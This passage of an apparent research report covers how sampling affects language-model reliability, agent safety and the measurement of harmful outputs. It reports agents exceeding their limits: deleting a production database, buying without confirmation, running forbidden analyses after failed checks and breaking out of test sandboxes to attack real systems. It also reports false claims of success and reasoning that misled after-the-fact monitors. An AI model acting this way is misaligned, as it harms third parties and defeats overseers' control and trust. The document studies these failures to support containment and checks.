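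In the experiments, all four models on the panel gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500, 3% of GPQA and 14% of MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. Some of the shared GPQA mistakes came from textbook habits, such as reporting a quantity in its usual unit when the question required another. A fifth model trained on the same textbooks might well make the same mistakes.

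### Checking what everyone agrees on

Panels can also judge claims instead of solving problems, but judges tend to make the same mistakes too. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. By the effective sample size formula, the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges.

The usual economy is to accept what a panel agrees on and investigate the rest. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, show why this can fail. They gave three small models 300 true claims and 300 copies with a changed number, such as a wrong year, and asked each model to accept or reject every claim from memory. They then tried several rules for deciding which claims the same three models should check again with a trusted reference text in front of them. Each figure is an average over ten random halves of the data:

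| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Judge calls with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept what the majority accepts | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Check only claims that split the panel | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Check only claims that the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking only the split verdicts misses every unanimous mistake. Checking only the accepted claims catches those mistakes but doesn't recover true claims that the panel rejected. Checking every claim fixes both problems, so the third rule makes sense only if references are hard to obtain.

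The zeros also depend on having exactly the right reference. On scientific claims, Zhou and Lin replaced the trusted text with three sentences from a simple keyword search. Checking accepted claims against those sentences cut false acceptances from 21.1% to 2.1%, but the share of true claims accepted fell from 59.5% to 32.6%. Without references, even a panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims, 21 of them unanimously.

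*JuryProbe* includes a test for deciding when a panel needs this extra check. The developer gives the panel claims known to be false and measures how often the judges miss the same ones. The test correctly found little shared error on an artificial set of self-contradictory claims. Zhou and Lin haven't shown that it can identify a safe panel on natural claims.

Long office tasks are harder because nobody has a reference text for the whole result. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt banking, law and consulting tasks ten times each. When all ten attempts gave the same value for an item, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts differed, at least one had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

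Their system uses the same model again, with access to the task's files, for two separate jobs: settling disputed values by going back to the sources, and looking for evidence against the values that all the attempts share. In their example, two reports give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and a third gives 120 million dollars. The files show that the first two used a draft and that 120 million is correct. They also show that the currency should be euros, which comparing the reports could not have revealed because all three said dollars.

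Across five sets of office and coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 49.6 points with a single attempt and 50.4 with a majority vote. Using these checks to choose an attempt raised the average to 53.7, and also correcting that attempt raised it to 56.1. When the model looked only for shared mistakes, with corrections allowed, the average was still 52.6. On the professional tasks, this search never overturned a value that all ten attempts had right, but it missed many shared errors. In about 70% of those misses, the model had correctly confirmed an intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

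### Answering only when enough samples agree

Agreement is often more useful for deciding whether to answer than for choosing the answer. Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, applied it to drawings of molecules in chemistry papers, which software has to convert into a machine-readable form. They ran four different recognition programs on 263 drawings with known structures and accepted a reading only if enough programs agreed. Liu did the same with the four-model panel on MATH-500:

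| Task | Answers accepted if | Share answered | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule drawings | Always | 100% | 74.5% |
| Molecule drawings | Two of four agree | 81.7% | 88.8% |
| Molecule drawings | Three of four agree | 52.1% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | Always | 100% | 95.6% |
| MATH-500 | Three of four agree | 94% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | All four agree | 85% | 99.5% |

When the system had to read every drawing, voting gained less than four points over the best single program, which scored 70.7%. Almost all the benefit came from leaving out doubtful readings.

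The number of programs that should have to agree depends on how much harm a wrong reading does. Requiring two to agree removes about 43 wrong readings and 5 right ones, which is worthwhile in nearly any use. Requiring three removes another 22 wrong readings but also another 56 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong reading does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. That seems likely for a database that will be used to train other models.

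The 98.5% is based on 137 accepted drawings, two of which were wrong, so the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 4.5%. But the three-of-four rule was also right 96% to 99% of the time on three other collections, including patent drawings. Guan and colleagues then used the system to label drawings from published papers. Chemists checked 400 of these labels and found 99.5% correct where at least three programs had agreed and 95.8% correct where only two had.

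Programs can also give the same useless answer. Without the filter that Guan and colleagues added, the system would have accepted 2,193 incomplete structures, such as fragments with a placeholder for part of the molecule.

On some subjects, no threshold for agreement is high enough to make the majority answer reliable. When Liu's panel was unanimous, it was right only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. A single model can do worse. In a study by Ding that Althoubi cites, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Ding used runs that students had submitted without recording the exact model version, so the figure is rough. Some of that agreement came from the position of the options. After Ding shuffled them, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that Ding also found confident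 errors recurring across different companies' models.

A developer also has to set the threshold again whenever the sampling settings change. Suppose that at temperature 1 a one-token answer has a 45% chance, a second has 30%, and five others have 5% each. At temperature 0.5 the first answer's chance rises to 66%, so it would now pass a 60% threshold even though the model has no new evidence for it. Providers that fix or change the temperature can therefore alter what a given level of agreement means. Changing the number of samples has a similar effect, since requiring three votes out of four is stricter than requiring three out of five.

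### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or chemical structures. In ordinary text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to a language model.
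3. Compute −Σ p_c × log p_c, where p_c is the share of answers in group c.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.3. A high value means the model may be making the answer up. The grouping can go wrong, for instance by treating "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers when the question only needs the year.

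Researchers usually score such a warning signal by the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for one kind of error, confabulation, which they define as a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, in one sample and G12D in the next. They said the method doesn't cover mistakes that a model has learned from its training data and repeats every time.

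Later tests show how much this exclusion matters. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the method scored only 0.58. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped too much to separate. Semantic entropy scored 0.60 on the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), while a detector that combined it with 30 other signals scored 0.82.

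*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in every sample. According to Althoubi's summary, semantic entropy scored 0.46 at detecting these errors and 0.88 at detecting the others. The low score follows almost by definition, because identical answers have zero entropy and no right answer can have less. More worryingly, these errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew larger.

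Better grouping can't solve this problem. When samples disagree, the model is spreading its probability over several answers, so at least some of them must be wrong. When the samples all agree, we learn only that the model strongly favors one answer, which could still be wrong. If a model answers one question correctly in all ten samples and another incorrectly in all ten, the agreement is the same for both, and drawing a hundred more samples wouldn't change that.

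In long answers, samples can agree more on an error when it follows another error. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long texts by four small Qwen3 models against the web. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in a run, even though there were nearly four times as many of the follow-on claims. A plausible reason is that once the text contains an invented detail, the model consistently generates later claims that fit it. A developer who can test only a few claims in a long answer should therefore not skip those that follow a doubtful one just because the samples agree on them.

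Signals from inside the model may do a little better than comparing its outputs. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which two models had given a probability of at least 95%. Over 68% of the confident errors persisted through ten new samples, and self-consistency scored 0.54 and 0.52 at separating right answers from wrong ones. The spread of probability over the remaining tokens scored 0.69 and 0.73, which is still weak.

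## Agents whose actions take effect before a check

An agent is a program that lets a language model act through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or changing database records. The methods described so far assume that someone can throw away a bad output. But payments, deletions and emails take effect immediately, so someone who checks later can only discover the damage.

When actions take effect before a check, retrying doesn't undo the failed attempts. Suppose an agent makes a payment correctly with probability p, and someone repeats the request until the payment is correct. The agent will make an average of (1 − p)/p wrong payments first, which is 0.11 at p = 90% and 2.3 at p = 30%. Pass@10, which doesn't count the wrong payments, is still 97% at p = 30%.

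*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two real cases. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation.

### How errors build up over a task

Small risks add up over an agent's steps as they do over the tokens of a long answer. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent and nothing is repaired, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99^50, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 99%, the agent's error rate must fall to about one in 5,000 steps.

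An agent that notices and fixes 90% of its errors reduces an error rate of 1% per step to 0.1%, and completes 50 steps correctly 95% of the time. But an agent can only repair what it can undo. If half of the errors are irreversible, the success rate drops to 76%, and even perfect repair of the other half would raise it only to 78%.

Errors aren't really independent either, because the agent reads the results of its earlier actions before choosing the next one. If it has changed the wrong customer's booking, it will probably email the wrong customer too. The second mistake adds to the harm but doesn't make a flawless run any less likely, because the first mistake has already ruled that out.

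### How much repeated runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues ran six combinations of model and agent software ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, at two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. For each combination and temperature, the best and worst of the ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual tasks varied more, but successes on some tasks offset failures on others in the overall scores.

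Temperature 0 delayed the point where runs separated but didn't make the scores any steadier. For one agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0.

Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Neither phrase is a mistake, so a checker that examined each step would have found nothing to reject when the runs diverged.

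Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with the temperature at 0 wherever the model allowed it. They measured consistency on each task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent, which is why this number is only useful alongside the success rate.

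Consistency was low for every model, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, much less than accuracy did. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. This is harmless if the actions only look things up, but an agent that pays a refund before verifying the customer's identity may pay the wrong person, even though it takes the same two actions as an agent that verifies first.

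### Where the variation comes from

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried to separate the causes of unreliability. They used OSWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

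They then ran each task three times under different conditions. The last column shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of tasks solved all three times:

| Cause | What the experiment changed | Effect on solving a task three times out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Temperature 0 and batch-invariant software | Qwen3-VL-8B −5.6, OpenCUA +5.5, UI-TARS +5.3 |
| Environment | Cosmetic differences on the screen | GPT-5 −3.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 −5.5, Kimi 2.5 −0.2 |
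| Ambiguous instructions | Clearer wording before the run | GPT-5 +12.2, Claude +6.1, Kimi +2.5 |
| Ambiguous instructions | Up to five retries, with an explanation of what was wrong | GPT-5 +17.8, Claude +9.4, Kimi +27.7 |
| Varying plans | A plan drawn from earlier runs and refined once | GPT-5 +7.5, Claude −1.1, Kimi +4.2 |

Removing the randomness from decoding raised two models' scores by about five points and lowered the third's by about as much. Results still varied considerably between attempts, and Qwen3-VL-8B solved 29.3% of tasks on an average attempt but only 16.6% on all three attempts. The model gave the same output for the same input, so these differences must have come from changes in the agent's input, such as a window that opened a moment later. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that an agent without randomness adapts less well to such small changes.

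The rows aren't directly comparable because the decoding test used small open-weight models and the others used much stronger ones. Nobody outside the companies could run the decoding test on GPT-5, because it requires a temperature of 1.

Clearer instructions gave larger gains for GPT-5, but the experiment overstates their benefit because the rewritten instructions drew on the program that graded the tasks, and no such program exists for a real customer's wishes. In practice, an agent could get clearer instructions by asking what the user means before it acts, which takes some of the user's time. Some of the gain from retries also came from having more attempts. When the agent learned only that it had failed, the gains were 10.3 points for GPT-5, 5.6 for Claude and 13.9 for Kimi. On a live system, even those retries would be safe only if the failed attempts had done no lasting harm.

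The plans also relied on information about which earlier runs had succeeded, which a live system lacks. Even so, they made Claude slightly less reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues think this happened because Claude often acted by running code, whose effects didn't show on the screen, so the feedback on its runs was incomplete.

### Results for current models

The strongest models of late 2026 solve more tasks, but they still don't solve them every time. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined five runs per task on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work through a command line:

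| Model | Tasks passed in the first run | Of these, failed in a later run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 (28%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 (49%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 (30%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 (58%) |

The runs came from a public leaderboard where each team chose its own settings and agent software, so the table doesn't reliably show which model is steadiest. Five runs per task also measure steadiness only roughly. On a set of professional tasks, Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's results moved between pass, partial credit and fail on 25% of 87 tasks. When they repeated the test on 50 of those tasks with the same settings, the share was 46%.

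*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 data-analysis tasks from industry. Depending on the model, at least one of three attempts followed the correct route on 23% to 37% of tasks, and all three attempts did on 10% to 29%.

### Making it safe to explore again

A developer can get back most of the freedom to sample by separating the agent's exploration from the moment when its actions take effect:

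| Measure | How it works | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable copy | The agent works on a copy of the system, which software can restore after each attempt | Building the copy, keeping it current and protecting the data in it | Anything the copy lacks, such as a bank's reply or another person's edits |
| Draft | The agent prepares a message or order, and someone else sends it | A reviewer's time, and delay | Errors that look normal, and anything the agent did while preparing the draft |
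| Dry run | The tool lists what a command would do without doing it | A preview function in every tool | Changes between the preview and the real run, and effects outside the tool |
| Reversible action | Deleted files go to a trash folder, or emails wait ten minutes before leaving | Storage, delay and the work of undoing | Errors that nobody notices in time |
| Check before commitment | A separate program or person must approve the exact action | Good actions rejected, and upkeep of the rules | Wrong actions that satisfy the rules |

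An agent that completes the 50-step task correctly 60% of the time leaves an error on the live system in four runs out of ten. If the agent works in a resettable copy instead, a program can check the final state and restore the copy after each rejection. If the program accepts every correct result and 10% of the wrong ones, about 94% of the accepted results are correct, after an average of 1.6 attempts. This is the same calculation as for drawing samples until one passes, and it works here because the rejected attempts don't change the live system.

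The developer must then transfer the accepted result itself, for instance by applying the recorded changes to the real database. Running the agent again on the live system would produce a new sample with a 60% chance of success. The software should also check that nobody has edited the same records since it made the copy, and start again if someone has.

Having a person approve the agent's drafts works well for messages and payments, because a copy of the system can't include the recipient. Human review can be slow, though, since 200 drafts at two minutes each take almost seven hours. Rabanser and colleagues say this kind of review has made coding assistants popular even though they are unreliable. They add that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unattended.

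With reversible actions, noticing the error matters more than making it cheap to undo. Let q be the chance of a wrong action, d the chance that someone notices in time, U the cost of undoing it and H the full harm. The expected loss per action is

q × (d × U + (1 − d) × H)

With q = 1%, d = 90%, U = $5 and H = $1,000, the expected loss is $1.05, compared with $10 if nothing can be undone. Making the undo free would save less than five cents, while noticing 99% of the errors instead of 90% would cut the loss to 15 cents. For some actions, undoing does little good even when it is free. For example, a company that sends a customer's medical records to a stranger can apologise, but the stranger has still read them.

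An agent doesn't need strict approval for every step. If only 3 of its 50 steps are irreversible and each goes wrong 1% of the time, the chance of an irreversible error is about 3%. A check that stops 90% of the wrong actions at those three steps reduces it to about 0.3%. Approval rules should cover totals as well as single actions, because a limit of $500 per payment doesn't stop ten payments of $490.

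The check also has to be able to block the action, because an agent may carry on after its own check fails. Peng and colleagues built their tasks to test this. In a typical task, the agent tests whether a factory process is stable, and should calculate how well the process meets its specifications only if it is. The models continued correctly 92% of the time on average when the evidence supported continuing, but they stopped or took another route only 19% of the time when the evidence called for that. In 174 cases, the agent correctly recorded the failed test and then ran the forbidden analysis anyway.

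The 19% figure is strict because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent never uses the result. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of these decision points, which is still a high rate for an agent that is supposed to check itself.

Telling the agents that stopping was acceptable helped some of them. GPT-6 Astra's share of correct stops rose from 23% to 79%, but its share of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1's share of correct stops rose from 17% to 44%, with no drop in correct decisions to continue. DeepSeek-v4-pro didn't improve at all. A locked tool is more dependable than a prompt, because software can withhold the next batch of data, or the money, until a separate program has confirmed the test result.

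An agent's report that it has finished is also weak evidence. On 97 professional tasks, Sediqin and colleagues confirmed 17 false claims of success by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet's false claims were overstatements that didn't hide a concrete defect. A program can inspect the resulting files or records without relying on the agent's account.

### When the test environment leaks

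All of this assumes that the copy is separate from the real world. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find a hidden piece of data by attacking a simulated network. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

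Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

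Anthropic attributes the incidents to two faults in the models and doesn't blame random sampling. The first is biased reasoning, because the models explained away evidence that the internet was real, and the second is recklessness in pursuing the task. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. A lower temperature is unlikely to prevent something a model does in most runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way in roughly 30% of runs, though only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

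Chance seems to have played a part in how one incident ended. The research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic restarted the model many times from earlier points in the same run, it usually kept attacking. Anthropic concludes that the stop may have been "a lucky outcome". Someone who had seen only the original run might have thought that the model would usually stop in that situation.

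Telling the models that they had no internet access did nothing to contain them, and it probably made matters worse by giving them a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The instructions also didn't list which systems the models could attack. That omission mattered for Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

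When Anthropic tested its monitors on this behaviour, the new live monitors, which can block an action, caught it reliably. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A check before an action takes effect should therefore judge the action and its target, and give little weight to the agent's explanation. Reviewing records afterwards was also slow. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January but came to light in August, after Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed it.

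In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

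Containment matters more when a developer samples many runs, because a misconfigured environment usually leaves every run uncontained, including the rare harmful ones. Before starting, the developer should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. The environment should also hold no working passwords or payment details, so that the agent has less to use if containment fails.

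Such a test finds access that was left open, but a capable model may also break through a barrier that was in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment earlier that July by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

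## Measuring how often a sampled model does harm

Much of what chatbots write reaches people without a reliable check, so a company that releases a chatbot needs to know how often it gives harmful answers. The usual test is to send the model a list of harmful requests, draw one answer to each and count the refusals.

Testing a sample of a model's answers can miss a rare harm. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws, 1,000 tests have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of producing one, but a million uses would produce about 100. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

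Drawing one answer per request is a sensible way to estimate the average failure rate, but it doesn't show how the risk is spread across requests. Suppose that model A always answers the same 5 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the rest, while model B has a 5% chance of answering each of them. With one answer per request, both fail about 5% of the time. With 20 answers per request, model A still fails on only 5 requests, but model B fails at least once on about 64. Developers can find and fix model A's five failures, but model B is harder to fix, and a persistent user can get a harmful answer from it by asking again.

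### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how steady refusals are in four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows how often the five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label:

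| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Temperature 1 produced the most flips but the lowest rate of full compliance with harmful requests, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that answers sampled at a high temperature may be too incoherent to help with the request, in which case the low rate would not mean the model was better at refusing.

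Many of the flips were between refusal and partial help. Across all 20 settings, an average of 24.9% of requests got more than one label. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, this fell to 11.4%. Stability also depended strongly on the kind of request. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Answers seem to vary most when it is unclear whether the request is harmful.

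Some of the flips came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Larsen ran it at its default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, but the judge labelled those identical answers inconsistently for 9 of those requests. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would account for about 51 of this model's 81 flips at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1, the judge gave inconsistent labels to only 1 of 643 sets of identical answers, so the rise in that model's flips from 5.1% to 23.6% must come mostly from the model. A tester can easily measure this noise by having the judge label the same answers twice.

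Larsen also worked out how many answers a tester needs to identify the most common label for a request. For Llama 3.1, a single answer's label matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. With three answers, these rates rose to 99.7% and 94.8%. Larsen therefore recommends one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

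These sample sizes are too small to find rare harm reliably. If a model complies with a request one time in ten, its most common label is refusal, so a tester who sees only refusals gets that label right but misses the harm. A tester would miss it 73% of the time with three answers and 35% of the time with ten.

### Compressed models

Developers often compress a model by quantization, storing each parameter with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter the size of the original and can run on a laptop. Rounding the parameters changes the token scores slightly, so it can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse, even with greedy decoding.

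In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested compression and temperature together by running nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged the roughly 322,000 answers. Among the models most prone to harmful answers, the share of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average rate of harm changed only modestly.

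Compression to 4 bits lowered the rate of harm or left it unchanged in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Combining compression with a high temperature usually did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their compressed copies under greedy decoding. In one test, 8-bit copies had about the same overall rate of harm as the originals, but the label changed on 3% to 10% of requests. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found a similar pattern for social bias in 50 compressed models. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score, and uncertain answers were 3 to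 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

Some of Kaya's 4-bit copies did shift the average, in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of adversarial requests and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%, though the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. In a different test, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Neither shift appeared when Kaya used other software to make the 4-bit copies.

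To find the cause, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. The random errors had an average effect close to zero, so the shifts depended on the exact pattern of rounding. A developer therefore can't judge whether a copy is safe from its number of bits. The developer has to compare each copy with its original on the same requests, and should include an 8-bit copy to see how many labels change without any important change in the model.

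### Whether temperature 0 is safer

Larsen recommends low temperatures where safety is critical. A low temperature does make behaviour more repeatable, apart from the variation that batching causes. But greedy decoding can settle on a harmful answer as firmly as on a refusal. Suppose that a single token decides whether a model refuses or complies. For four different requests, the chance of compliance then changes with temperature like this:

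| Request | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 1.2% | 0% |
| C | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| D | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| Average | 28% | 25% | 25% |

The average hardly changes, but at temperature 0 everyone who sends request D gets the harmful answer and nobody else does. Temperature 0 therefore makes a model safer if many requests are like A and B and few are like D, but more dangerous if many are like D. The failure on D is easy to find, though, because a single test shows it.

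Measurements on small models give mixed results on whether higher temperatures increase harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports more harm at temperature 0.7 than at 0 for all its Llama-based models, but no clear difference for the Mistral-based ones. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found that the sampling settings barely affected how often Llama 2 13B Chat did harm in a single attempt, while the smaller 7B version did somewhat more harm at higher temperatures. In the same experiments, more requests had a non-negligible chance of getting a harmful answer when the temperature was higher. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. That could easily be luck, but it shows that a lower temperature doesn't guarantee a safer answer.

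The largest contrast comes from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models, first once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
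| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Anything that happens once in 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 draws, so a model could reach 74% while nearly all its answers are harmless. The result therefore doesn't mean that a single answer at temperature 1 is far more dangerous than a greedy one. The judge was also a model, and its rare mistakes would accumulate over many draws in the same way. It can't have made one false alarm per 10,000 answers across all models and requests, since it flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, but some of the rarest "harms" may be grading errors.

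The results do show that greedy tests are a poor guide to the safety of a product that samples. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the greedy column, but their ranking after 1,000 samples was the reverse of their ranking after only a few. A company that runs its model at temperature 1 should test it at temperature 1, with the same compression and instructions that customers will get.

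### What companies measure before release

It is unclear whether refusals are as unstable in the strongest models. The largest model Larsen tested has 12 billion parameters, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra because users can't set the temperature of these models. Public evidence on the strongest models comes mainly from system cards, the safety reports companies publish with new models.

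Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model's answers were harmless 94.67% of the time (± 0.73 points) when developers used it without a system prompt, and 99.53% of the time (± 0.08) with the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service. That prompt cut the share of harmful answers to less than a tenth of what it was without one, a much larger effect than temperature had in most of the tests on small models. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the answers it counted as harmful discouraged the activity but still gave some practical detail. The description of these tests doesn't give the temperature or the number of answers per request, and refers to an earlier card for the method.

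For longer conversations, the margins of error are much wider. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% of conversations without a system prompt, compared with 54% for Mythos 5. Both figures have a margin of error of 14 points, which is too wide to tell which model is better. A new set of tests on influence operations samples ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. Ten are enough to reveal a common failure, but if the model fails 5% of the time in a scenario, there is a 60% chance that all ten will look fine.

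OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one test in which the model talks with automated adversaries and passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. Most of the card's other tests use requests that OpenAI chose because earlier models handled them badly, so OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also says that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

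To forecast how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, OpenAI replays real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
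4. Have another model check each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and count them.
5. After release, measure the real rates in the same way and compare.

Researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. Counting retrospective forecasts for two earlier models, most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

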